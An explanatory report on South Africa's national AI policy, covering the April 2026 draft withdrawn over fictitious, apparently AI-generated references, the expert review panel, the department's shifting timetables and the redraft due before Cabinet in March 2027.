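# South Africa's delayed national AI policy: the redraft due before Cabinet in March 2027

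## The announcement and the steps still ahead

South Africa's planned national AI policy will set out how the government intends to support, use and regulate artificial intelligence. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) published a draft in April 2026, but its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the same month because its reference list contained publications that do not exist. DCDT is now writing a replacement. By the end of October 2026, Jeanette Morwane, a senior DCDT official, had said that the redraft would not go to Cabinet before March 2027. She said Cabinet would then decide only whether to publish it for public comment; adoption is a separate, later decision.

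Morwane was acting deputy director-general when she presented an earlier, faster timetable to Parliament in May. News of the slower one appeared on 29 October in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), a report for the news site TechCentral that described the redraft as "due before cabinet by March 2027". Two days later, the news site iAfrica published *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), which instead said that Cabinet's approval for comment was "not due before March 2027".

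"By March" sets a latest date and "not before March" an earliest one, so a reader of only one report could be misled. The phrases also describe different events. Van Rooyen was writing about when the redraft reaches Cabinet, and Whitehead about when Cabinet releases it to the public. Both can be true if the redraft arrives and is approved within March, which Morwane's statement also implies. The government's 2026/27 financial year, in which DCDT had undertaken to finish the whole policy, ends on 31 March 2027.

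March was already the target in September. At GovTech 2026, a conference on technology in government, Malatsi committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, a Daily Maverick column (Schutters, 2026). Four days after that column, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) described the redraft as "now slipping to March 2027". According to the October reports, nobody outside government will see the text until Cabinet has agreed to release it. The phrase "ready by March" in Schutters's headline is therefore accurate only if it means ready for ministers to consider.

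It is less clear what the 30 November deadline in van Rooyen's headline was for. The timetable that DCDT gave Parliament in May had the redraft reaching Cabinet by November, so 30 November was the last day of the old target. Once the Cabinet date had moved to March, the deadline can only have marked an earlier stage, most plausibly the completion of a text fit to circulate inside government. MPs were also short of information, as TechCentral reported in *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) on 24 November, six days before the deadline. It is unclear whether the drafting team met it.

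### What a national policy is

A national policy has less legal force than an Act of Parliament. Cabinet, which consists of the president, the deputy president and the ministers, can adopt a policy on its own. The policy then guides departments' work, budgets and proposed laws. By itself it places no duty on companies or citizens, and no regulator can fine anyone for ignoring it. An Act begins as a bill that Parliament must pass and the president must sign, and the courts then enforce it. MPs on the National Assembly portfolio committee that oversees DCDT can question officials about the AI policy and press them on dates, but the policy does not need their vote.

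Even official sources blur the distinction between a policy and a bill. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews, called the April document "the bill", although it was a draft policy. Officials also had not decided early on whether to stop at a policy. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), three researchers at the think tank Research ICT Africa, wrote in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that officials meant their first framework to lead to "a National AI Policy or an AI Act".

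The March submission is therefore an early step towards binding rules. To impose new duties on companies that build or use AI, the government must either use powers in an existing statute or take a bill through Parliament. DCDT's February 2026 plan put sector strategies, ethical guidelines and regulations after the policy, and regulations also need an Act to authorise them.

### The route through government

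The steps follow a fixed order, and the first draft went through most of them. DCDT drafts a text and has its social and economic effects assessed. Clusters of departments then examine it, and Cabinet decides whether to publish it for comment. If Cabinet approves, DCDT publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and the public has 60 days to respond. DCDT then revises the text and takes it back to Cabinet, which can then adopt it.

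The first round of drafting was slow. Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general in DCDT, told the portfolio committee in February 2026 that background work had begun in 2020 and that South Africa had led the development of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021. ITWeb, a technology news site, reported the briefing in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026). *AI regulation progress in South Africa* (2026), a bulletin for employers from the law firm Fasken, traces the policy to a National AI plan that the government launched at the University of Johannesburg in 2024. DCDT also set up an expert advisory council on AI in April of that year.

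The *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) followed in August. Its subtitle describes it as a step "towards the development of" a national policy, and one section covers the country's policy-making life cycle. Mashologu said that its drafters had compared strategies from the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, along with the European Union's AI Act. Mashologu and Fasken both date its release to August, but Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* gives 25 October, with comments due by 29 November. Perhaps DCDT released the document in August and invited formal comment in October. iAfrica reported that the resulting policy draft drew on 32 submissions from interested parties.

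The draft then went through the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, which requires a department to estimate a proposal's costs and benefits and identify the groups it will affect. The AI draft received its certificate in early February 2026, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The clusters are groups of departments whose work overlaps. Directors-general, the departments' most senior civil servants, review a proposal in their cluster, and ministers meet in clusters of their own, so that other departments can raise objections before the full Cabinet meets. An AI policy affects nearly every department. According to Mashologu, all five clusters had agreed by late February 2026 that the draft should go to Cabinet. Another round of cluster committees was still due in early March. iAfrica's *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027* describes this last stage as a review by the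 ministers of the economic cluster and then by a Cabinet committee.

Cabinet dealt with the draft at its meeting of 25 March 2026, which SAnews reports together with a special sitting on 1 April. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced the decision on 2 April, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). Cabinet had approved only the draft's publication. Malatsi later described the text as "the foundation of a document that would seek external contributions", and DCDT called it a work in progress. If Cabinet approves the redraft in March 2027, that decision will likewise release the text without committing the government to anything in it.

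The draft was then gazetted on 10 April, with comments open until 10 June. Malatsi announced its withdrawal on 26 April, but the formal notice appeared in a Gazette dated 12 June, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes the notice as taking effect only on publication. The comment period therefore formally stayed open for more than six weeks after the minister announced the withdrawal, and ended two days before the withdrawal took effect.

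The first draft never reached the last two steps, revision after public comment and a final Cabinet decision, so DCDT has yet to handle either for this policy. The revision can be light or heavy, and the final Cabinet decision turns a draft into government policy.

An independent panel of experts advises the minister on the redraft, and a DCDT team writes it. Under its terms (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*), the panel must review a draft policy and a draft discussion document at the end of the drafting phase and give a final advisory opinion. The first draft faced no such check. The impact certificate of February 2026 covered the old text, so if the redraft differs in substance, it may well need a new assessment and have to go through the clusters again, both before Cabinet meets in March 2027.

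### Three timetables in one year

DCDT has worked to three sets of dates since February 2026. Mashologu presented the first to the portfolio committee that month. Malatsi and Morwane presented the second on 26 May, a month after the withdrawal. The third emerged in September and October.

| Stage | Target in February 2026 | Target in May 2026 | Target since September–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
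| Draft before Cabinet, for approval to publish | Later in March 2026 | By November 2026 | March 2027 |
| Publication for comment | Straight after Cabinet, for 60 days | January 2027 | After Cabinet approval; no date |
| Finished policy | During 2026/27, if possible by the middle of the year | By 31 March 2027 | No date |
| Regulations and guidelines | By 2027/28 | No date | No date |

The dates given in February referred to two different endpoints. Mashologu expected to finalise the policy itself in the 2026/27 financial year, and the whole package, with regulations and guidelines, by 2027/28. Lawyers advising companies used the first date. Baker McKenzie told clients in *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) to expect a final policy in 2026/27, and Michalsons said the final version was due by March 2027. Reports for a general audience tended to use the second. Mawson (2026),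 in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase*, gave 2027/28 as the likely year of implementation.

Some MPs at the February briefing thought the 2027/28 target was too late and asked whether the department could bring it forward. Mashologu answered that if gazetting went ahead the following month, DCDT should be finalising the policy by the middle of the next financial year, around the end of September 2026. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, agreed that the time frames needed another look.

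DCDT nearly kept to the first stage of that plan. Cabinet took up the draft in March, as intended, and gazetting slipped only from late March to 10 April. The year between the first Cabinet decision and the one now due therefore comes mostly from the withdrawal and the time DCDT has taken to write a second draft, with little of it due to the usual cluster and Cabinet process.

In May the department gave itself about six months for that work. According to MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced*, publication would have to wait for a lengthy review and a report with recommendations from the expert panel. TechCentral reported that Morwane told the committee the redraft would go to Cabinet by November, before its public release. She gave January 2027 as the target for public comment, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy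 after earlier withdrawal* (2026). MyBroadband called the January text the "next and final draft", but it could still change after public comment.

The May timetable was tight. If DCDT had published the draft on 1 January 2027, a 60-day comment period would have closed on 2 March. Publication on 31 January would have pushed the close to 1 April, one day into the next financial year. That left the department at most four weeks to read the responses, revise the policy, take it back through government and obtain Cabinet's final approval by 31 March. Malatsi told MPs that the aim was to finish the policy by the end of the financial year, "taking into consideration that there are various dependencies", including Cabinet and the rules on publishing drafts. Even if the redraft had reached Cabinet on time in November, almost everything would have had to go right for the department to finish by the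 end of March.

Under the May plan, South Africa would have had an AI policy by 31 March 2027. That date is now the deadline for ministers to see a draft, four months later than the May plan had scheduled that step, and DCDT has set no new date for finishing the policy.

The first draft's timetable gives a rough idea of what would follow Cabinet approval in March 2027. That draft was gazetted on 10 April 2026, 16 days after the Cabinet meeting of 25 March. With the same interval, a redraft approved on 1 March would be gazetted on 17 March, and a 60-day comment period would end on 16 May. Approval on 31 March would lead to gazetting on 16 April and a comment deadline of 15 June. If the interval is counted from the special sitting of 1 April 2026, it shrinks to nine days, and the gazetting and comment deadlines would fall a week earlier. The public would therefore first see the redraft about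 eleven or twelve months after Malatsi withdrew the first draft, and comments would close between early May and mid-June 2027. These estimates rest on a single precedent, and a crowded Cabinet agenda or an objection in the clusters would change them.

There is less evidence for how long the process will take after public comment closes. Mashologu's February plan implied about four months for revision and adoption, from the end of May to the end of September. The same interval would put a finished policy in September or October 2027. The previous round suggests a longer wait. Comments on the 2024 framework closed on 29 November 2024, and Cabinet did not see the resulting draft until 25 March 2026, almost sixteen months later. Amending a complete draft is less work than turning a framework into an 86-page policy, but the public has never had a full, uninterrupted chance to comment on a complete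 draft of this policy, and the volume of responses could be large. Neither interval is a forecast, and DCDT has not forecast when Cabinet will make its final decision.

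## How invented references brought down the first draft

On 24 April 2026 the news site News24 reported that several academic articles in the first draft's reference list did not exist. On Sunday 26 April Minister Malatsi announced that he was withdrawing the draft, which had been open for comment for only sixteen days. The formal steps to withdraw it took until June.

News24 may not have been alone in finding fault with the draft. An organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April to raise problems with it, according to *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, Moonstone's account of the parliamentary hearing in May. Moonstone and a journal editorial, *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, both date News24's report to 25 April. Malatsi acted within two days of either date.

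### Checking the reference list

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) ends with 67 numbered references. Twenty-eight of them are submissions on the 2024 framework, from bodies such as Microsoft, the power utility Eskom and the Information Regulator. Sixteen of the other 39 give a journal and a volume number, so anyone can check them against the journal's archive. News24 reviewed the whole list, and its article *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gives five of those sixteen as examples of fictitious entries.

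| Entry in the draft | Journal cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Babatunde and Mnguni (2023), on regulating AI | AI Policy Journal | News24 found no evidence that the journal exists |
| Burman and Sewpersadh (2022), on legal frameworks | South African Journal of Philosophy | The managing editor said the journal had published no such article |
| Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh (2022), on ethics in emerging economies | AI & Society | The editor-in-chief could not locate it; News24 did not find it on Google Scholar |
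| Karr and Smith (2023), on digital rights | Journal of African Law | The article is not in the cited issue, and News24 found no sign of it elsewhere |
| Smith and Mahomed (2021), on social justice | Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy | The managing editor said no issue contained that title or that pair of authors |

The Burman and Sewpersadh entry cites "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", in volume 41, issue 2, pages 207 to 217. The journal is real, the numbers have the usual form, and eleven pages is a normal length for an article, so the fake comes to light only when someone asks the journal. Dominic Griffiths, its managing editor, called the reference "definitely an AI hallucination". He told News24 that the journal had published no such article and that nobody with the surname Burman had ever written for it, which makes an innocent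 slip, such as a wrong volume number, unlikely.

The strength of the evidence varies across the five. Two managing editors gave flat denials, while the editor of AI & Society said only that he "can't locate" the article. For the Journal of African Law, News24 relied on its own search. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three citations for the reporters and concluded that they did not exist. He then put them to an AI tool, which gave the same result, but this adds little because AI tools can also be wrong about what exists. Malatsi removed any remaining doubt about the main finding on 26 April, when he said that the department's internal questions had confirmed "various fictitious sources", though he did not say how many.

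The full count is still uncertain. News24 wrote that "at least six" references were fictitious, named five, and said it could not establish the total beyond doubt. By June, ITWeb was writing "as many as six", which turned a minimum into a maximum. Six of the 67 references is about 9%, but that share understates the problem because many of the entries are consultation submissions. The five that News24 named are almost a third of the sixteen entries that cite a journal and volume.

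### How a language model produces a false citation

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Academic references follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and a model learns that pattern well. If a user asks for sources on AI law in South Africa, the model generates plausible surnames, a recent year, a title in the subject's usual vocabulary, a suitable journal, and believable volume and page numbers, each likely to follow the pieces before it. The model can do this without searching published articles, so it can produce a well-formed reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

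Language models often cite famous papers correctly because their training text mentions those papers many times. Papers on narrow subjects appear less often, so a model is more likely to attach an invented article to a real journal. Researchers call this a hallucination. Anné Verhoef, who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that it happens because AI applications "are programmed to always provide an answer". "Always" is too strong, since developers can train a model to decline to answer or connect it to a search engine. These measures reduce false citations, but people still need to check the citations.

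The five named entries fit this description closely. Four cite real journals, and every title concerns AI in South Africa or in Africa. None has a web link or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to articles, although eight of the other eleven journal entries do. Genuine references often lack a DOI too, so a missing one doesn't prove that a reference is fake, but a proofreader could sensibly have checked those entries first.

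### What officials said had happened

DCDT first played the problem down, telling News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". Malatsi disagreed two days later in a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken reproduced in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without proper verification.

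On 26 May, Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, told the portfolio committee that ChatGPT had been used to edit the policy document, ITWeb reported. According to Moonstone, she said that the two officials whom the department had by then suspended had not disclosed this during drafting and acknowledged it only afterwards. She did not say outright that ChatGPT had produced the false references, and editing is a narrower task than writing or research. However, the form of the entries and the admitted use of the tool strongly suggest that it did.

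Jordan-Dyani also traced the references to a document from Chile. Officials had translated it from Spanish into English and used it as background. She called it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references". Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the committee, asked whether the false references had passed from the Chilean text into South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this and said the matter was still under investigation.

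The Chilean explanation is hard to reconcile with the entries News24 named. A Chilean document would be unlikely to cite five articles about AI in Africa, four of them about South Africa. Perhaps someone used ChatGPT to adapt the translated text to South African conditions, and it generated local-looking sources. This is speculation, but it would connect the two accounts.

Malatsi put much of the blame on the lack of disclosure. He told MPs that the ministry had seen no sign of undeclared AI use when it worked on the document, and that the department had no system for detecting it. He also accepted fault himself, saying "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". That failure seems more important than the lack of disclosure. Had the drafters declared their use of ChatGPT, someone might have looked harder at the bibliography, but an ordinary check of the references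 would have shown that the AI Policy Journal could not be found, even if nobody knew about ChatGPT.

His account in September was consistent with this. Whitehead quoted him as saying "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", and Schutters reported his claim that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft. The two remarks suggest that the ministry argued with the department about the policy's content but did not check the sources it cited.

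The reference list of the Department of Home Affairs' revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection also contained AI-invented sources, and on 30 April the department said it was suspending two senior officials over them. McLeod (2026), in *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references*, noted that this was the second such case in a Cabinet-approved document in less than a week. Malatsi later told MPs that DCDT had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and the Home Affairs case suggests that the systems problem extended beyond DCDT.

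### The withdrawal, the suspensions and the new rules

The withdrawal required more than Malatsi's announcement on X. ITWeb reported that he informed the chair of the portfolio committee by letter on 28 April. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Cabinet, which had authorised the draft's publication, also approved its withdrawal, and that Ntshavheni announced this at a briefing on 5 June. The Gazette notice of 12 June cancelled the April publication and withdrew the draft "in its entirety", so DCDT could not just correct the reference list and continue the same consultation.

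Moyo (2026) reported on 1 May, in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, that the department had meanwhile placed two unnamed officials on precautionary suspension with immediate effect. A precautionary suspension removes people from work during an inquiry. Some MPs feared that the two would be made scapegoats, and Jordan-Dyani stressed to MPs that the suspension was not a finding of guilt. She said on 26 May that the investigation was in its final stages. The department had appointed an investigating officer and disciplinary chairpersons, expected hearings to begin within weeks, and planned to finish the process within 60 days.

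Sixty days from that hearing would have ended on 25 July. ITWeb reported in mid-June that the investigation was still under way. Its outcome is unclear, including whether it settled the question of the Chilean document or led to any penalty.

DCDT has also written internal rules on the use of AI, although reports differ on their status in late May. Moonstone reported that the department had begun to develop a responsible-use framework, while The Citizen, a daily newspaper, said the department had already imposed a "Responsible AI Use Policy". By mid-June, according to ITWeb, the framework had passed through the department's governance structures and DCDT was enforcing it.

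The rules allow staff to use AI. Officials told the committee that staff would have to disclose that use and validate the output, and that a responsible person would have to answer for it. Jordan-Dyani also wanted verification that does not depend on staff disclosing their AI use, which addresses the weakness that let the invented references through. DCDT is working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other departments. The withdrawn draft had itself called for much of this, including human oversight of generative AI and training for public servants in its use.

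### Whether the false sources supported any proposal

On 26 May Malatsi told MPs that, until the invented references were exposed, "much of the substance of the draft policy had not been widely contested", The Citizen reported. If he is right, the references were a serious embarrassment, but the policy was otherwise acceptable and DCDT could keep most of the text. One way to test this is to check which claims the false sources were used to support.

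None of the five named fictitious references supported a specific proposal. They appear only in the closing list, not in any of the draft's 24 footnotes. Twenty-two of the footnotes are in the passages that define artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning. Another cites a method for thinking about the future, and the last gives the source of a quotation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The footnotes stop on page 21 of 86, before the draft introduces its proposed AI Commission, regulator, ombudsperson and insurance fund. News24 did not name the sixth fictitious reference, so its position in the draft is unknown.

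The department's first response was correct in the narrow sense that deleting the five entries would leave every proposal unchanged. But the same is true of most of the genuine entries. Only 15 of the 67 listed references appear in a footnote, so a reader cannot tell what the other 52 contributed. Some of the footnoted sources are also odd choices. For example, the draft cites a study of stock-price prediction in Nepal to support a general statement about machine learning in healthcare, finance and digital markets. The draft's most striking economic figure, a forecast that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030, has no footnote.

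The draft nevertheless described its own development as "evidence-based". The false entries helped it seem so, because their titles suggested there was local research on the very questions the policy raised. Fourie predicted that doubts would spread from the references to "the credibility of the entire document". The department has asked the expert panel to recommend credible sources to replace the fictitious ones, but replacing one unused reference with another would not strengthen any proposal. The redraft would have to link its sources to the claims they support.

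Malatsi's claim about the lack of opposition is weaker than it sounds. When News24 published its report, the text had been public for 14 days, less than a quarter of the comment period. Organisations planning to respond had good reason to still be reading the 86-page policy. The withdrawal then removed most of their incentive to finish, so nobody can know how much opposition a full consultation would have produced. Article One's letter shows that at least one group had raised problems by 24 April, but it is unclear whether these concerned the proposals or the sources.

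Malatsi's view has some support. The April draft grew out of the 2024 framework, which had already been through a round of comment, so its general direction was not new. Fasken expected that direction to survive the withdrawal because the framework was still in place. But the draft added a good deal to the framework and left much of it open. It set out four regulatory approaches and recommended a combination of them, marked several other choices simply as options, and was described in its explanatory note as "a point of departure". Two weeks without wide objection is therefore poor evidence that the public accepted it. Cabinet did not treat the substance as settled either. Ntshavheni said the rework was meant to ensure that the policy "achieves its intended goals", which requires more than correcting the references.

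## The department's case for a slower, expert-reviewed redraft

Malatsi ordered a full review of the April draft. If the invented references had been its only fault, DCDT could have corrected the reference list and reopened the consultation within weeks. In his budget speech to the National Assembly on 12 May 2026, he called withdrawal "the only way to ensure that we reintroduce a credible policy", ITWeb reported. He gave no date for the new draft in that speech, according to TechCentral.

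### The argument for taking longer

The department's first reason for a slower redraft is the harm a second failure would do. Malatsi told the portfolio committee on 26 May that the next text had to be "free from any of the avoidable faults that this one fell into", and Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, told MPs that withdrawal was necessary to restore credibility, according to Reuters. The first withdrawal has already delayed the policy by about a year. Another would probably delay it by as much again, and the public would have little reason to trust a third draft. Waiting a few months is a smaller setback, although it also delays any regulations meant to follow the policy.

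The second part of the case is that the experts would help to base the policy on "the best available evidence aligned with South Africa's priorities", as Morwane told MPs. Benjamin Rosman, the AI researcher who chairs the expert panel, said in Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel* that he wants to establish where AI could do the most good in South Africa, where its risks are most serious, and what institutions the country needs to govern and use it. Correcting a bibliography would not settle these questions. Rosman thinks the policy has to protect people from harm, enable economic growth and build national capability at the same time. He argued that a country will miss the opportunity if it only regulates, and may deepen inequality if it only chases innovation.

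Officials also want the public to comment on a draft it can take seriously. A useful response to an 86-page policy takes days or weeks, and people who had begun one in April lost that work when Malatsi withdrew the draft. If respondents suspect that the sources are false, they will spend their time checking them instead of debating the proposals. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) also argued that the revised draft must win back public trust, in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy*, an opinion piece for Daily Maverick.

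Malatsi told MPs in May that "we must move with speed" to avoid "a prolonged period of a policy vacuum". His case at that point supported a review of about six months, with the redraft reaching Cabinet in November, so the later move to March needs a separate justification.

### The withdrawal as an opportunity

Some lawyers outside government welcomed the withdrawal because they thought the draft needed more work. In the most detailed version of this view, *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lawyers at the international firm DLA Piper argued that the draft had shortcomings apart from its false references. They wrote that it treated AI mainly as a technology to govern and gave developers little idea of how the state would help them build models or obtain computing power. It also relied on data centres and networks that South Africa has yet to build.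 They suggested public-private partnerships to pay for these, and urged the government to use existing laws where it could instead of duplicating them.

The lawyers also listed questions the draft had left open. It proposed an insurance "superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear, but they could not tell who would pay for the fund or how compensation would be calculated. It proposed a code of conduct for AI professionals without making clear who counts as one. It would also have required companies to explain decisions made with AI "sufficiently", without indicating what was sufficient.

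The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) made a similar argument about process, calling the withdrawal an opportunity for greater transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who lectures at Stellenbosch University, was more cautious. In Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot*, he considered the fake references a serious failure but no reason to abandon the policy process, and compared them to the non-existent authorities that some lawyers have cited in court after using AI.

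These are good reasons to improve the draft, but weaker reasons to withdraw it. The consultation was due to run until 10 June, so DLA Piper and the academy could have raised all these points as comments, and DCDT would have had to revise the text before Cabinet adopted it. The withdrawal changed the order of work, so experts now examine the proposals before the public does. That helps if a proposal is as incomplete as the superfund was. But DLA Piper expected later regulations to answer many of the open questions, so the redraft does not have to settle them all. The firm also warned clients that the path to an AI policy or regulation had become "longer and more uncertain".

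### The panel and its five tasks

Malatsi appointed the seven panel members with effect from 1 May, five days after he announced the withdrawal, according to the state-backed Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). He named them publicly in the budget speech on 12 May.

| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at Wits University; director of its Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute | AI research |
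| Vukosi Marivate | Associate professor at the University of Pretoria; director of its African Institute for Data Science and AI | Data science and AI |
| Alison Gillwald | Professor at the University of Cape Town; Research ICT Africa | Digital policy |
| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans | Technology law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | National planning |
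| Jabu Mtsweni | Executive cluster manager at CSIR | Cybersecurity and data governance |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys | Law, probably privacy and cyberlaw |

The panel's members are unpaid. Malatsi told MPs that DCDT would cover only logistics, such as transport and a venue for in-person meetings, The Citizen reported. This saves money, but members with full-time jobs have to fit the review around their other work, which limits how quickly the panel can work. The department also required each member to declare conflicts of interest.

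Some MPs asked whether appointing outsiders was an admission that the government did not have the capability to lead AI policy. "The truth of the matter is we don't", Malatsi replied, according to Moonstone. He said he hoped officials would learn from the experts during the review. His admission considerably strengthens the case for a panel, but it is also a concern because the same department will write the redraft.

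Mzekandaba listed the panel's five tasks:

1. The panel assesses the positions in the April draft. It considers whether they are sound, whether the evidence is adequate, and whether they fit international practice and a "framing document" from DCDT. The framing document sets out the government's priorities, the constitutional and legislative principles that apply, and the direction of the review.
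2. It identifies passages that DCDT should revise, expand or remove, and gives reasons.
3. It recommends verified, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and to strengthen the evidence for the main proposals.
4. It gives written opinions on specific questions that the minister refers to it.
5. When drafting ends, it reviews the draft policy and a draft discussion document. It then issues a final opinion on whether they accurately reflect its recommendations and whether any material concerns remain.

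The first two tasks give the panel plenty of room to criticise. It can tell Malatsi that the case for an AI Commission is poor and that the section on it should be cut. But it was not asked to design a new policy. It starts from the withdrawn draft, which, according to MyBroadband, Malatsi said would be the basis for the new one, and from a framing document in which the department has already set the direction.

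Morwane told MPs that the panel advises the minister and does not draft the policy. Early news coverage had suggested a bigger role, with ITWeb writing two weeks before, on 12 May, that the panel would "drive the development" of the policy. Malatsi can accept or reject the panel's recommendations, and a team in the department then rewrites the text. DCDT remains responsible for all of it, including the references.

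### The drafting team and its stages

In May, Malatsi described the drafters as an "internal team" that would also support the panel. The Citizen quoted him as saying this would give Parliament a prominent role in finalising the policy, whereas ITWeb and MyBroadband reported him as saying the department would keep a prominent role. Their version is almost certainly right, since the department does the drafting.

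By October the drafting team may have included bodies other than DCDT. Whitehead's report of 31 October is tagged "State Security Agency", South Africa's civilian intelligence service. The tag suggests that the agency has some connection with the redraft, possibly a seat on the drafting team, but this is weak evidence, and only DCDT's place is certain. An intelligence service could reasonably advise on cybersecurity. But if it is helping to write the policy, the public has a stronger interest in knowing who drafted which parts.

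Under the May plan, the panel would spend June on orientation, review the draft by theme in July and consolidate its recommendations in August. DCDT would draft through September, the panel would give its final review in October, and the redraft would go through Cabinet in November and December. In Moonstone's version, the advisory work ran through July and August and the drafting began in August, so the two may have overlapped. Either way, seven unpaid experts had about two months to assess the whole policy, and the drafters had one or two months to rewrite it.

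Rosman also said it was vital that the process be consultative and draw on industry, civil society, labour and the public sector as well as researchers and lawyers. Morwane told MPs that this engagement would happen outside the panel, before the revised draft came back for public comment. The redraft stays unpublished until Cabinet approves its release, so anyone DCDT consults before then may have to respond to questions or summaries instead of the text.

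### Reasons given and reasons inferred

The reasons officials gave in May explain why they wanted a review, but not why it has taken longer than planned. In September, Malatsi committed to a Cabinet date of March instead of November. The official reason for the change is unclear.

One plausible explanation is that the policy's design changed during the review. In late July, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the government would provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. DCDT had set aside July for the panel's advisory review, with drafting to begin soon afterwards. A structural change then would have forced the drafters to rework much of an 86-page text organised around new national bodies.

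Staffing may also have slowed the work, since Malatsi had conceded a shortage of expertise and DCDT had suspended two officials. A new impact assessment and more cluster meetings may account for some of the delay. Any of these could explain several weeks, and together they could easily explain four months, but these explanations are inferences.

Rosman's public remarks in November and December were mostly about the policy's content. According to van Rooyen's *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (2026), he said on 26 November that he expected heavy job losses from AI but that the policy could not yet fully address them. He discussed jobs again, along with the redraft and who is accountable when AI goes rogue, in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), an interview of nearly an hour published on 4 December. The November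 remark suggests that the work had advanced far enough for Rosman to know some of the policy's limits, but it does not show that the drafters had finished or that they needed until March.

### How much of the work needs ten months

The panel began work in May 2026, and Cabinet is due to see the redraft in March 2027, at least ten months later. Checking references accounts for very little of that time. The April draft listed 39 sources besides the consultation submissions, which the department should already have on file. At an hour each, one person could check those 39 in about a week.

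Assessing the proposals takes longer. TechCentral counted seven new institutions in the April draft, including an AI Ethics Board and a National AI Safety Institute. For each one, somebody has to estimate the cost, decide whether it needs an Act of Parliament, and find out which existing regulators already do part of its job. Some of the answers have to come from other departments. Several months is reasonable for this work, and the two months DCDT gave the panel look short.

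The panel's work is therefore a good argument for the six months from May to October. But the May plan already had room for all five tasks, so that work does little to justify the four months added later. Either DCDT badly underestimated the work or the work changed.

If a second withdrawal would delay the policy by another year, as the first did, then on time alone the four extra months are justified only if they reduce the chance of a second withdrawal by at least 33 percentage points. A draft that seven experts had already reviewed seems unlikely to carry so large a risk, and a week spent on its references would remove much of the risk that remained. A second failure would also damage public trust in DCDT, so extra caution is more worthwhile than this rough calculation suggests. Even so, the better defence of the March date is that the extra time produces better proposals, and nobody can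 judge whether it does until the text is public.

### Whether the panel would catch the same mistake

Malatsi told MPs that the panel would "authenticate all references", but its written tasks are narrower. The panel is to recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones, and later to say whether the redraft reflects its advice and whether material concerns remain. A member who noticed a false reference in the new text would report it as a concern, but none of the five tasks requires anyone to look up every source that DCDT's drafters have added.

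The panel gives its final opinion when drafting ends, but clusters of departments and Cabinet can still ask for changes after that. If DCDT edits the redraft in early 2027 to meet another department's objections, and staff again use ChatGPT, new errors could enter after the panel has signed off. The department's rules on disclosing and validating AI use should catch them if staff follow the rules. A last check of the references in the exact version that goes to the Government Gazette would be more dependable and take little work.

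The panel protects better against weak policy than against false citations. Its members have the expertise to spot an unsupported proposal, and the fifth task requires them to put any remaining concerns in writing. The effect of those concerns depends on who gets to read them.

The five tasks do not require Malatsi to publish the panel's opinions or to explain why he has rejected any of its advice. TechCentral reported that the officials rewriting the policy told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them. If the committee that oversees DCDT could not get a briefing, the panel's written opinions are unlikely to appear before Cabinet decides.

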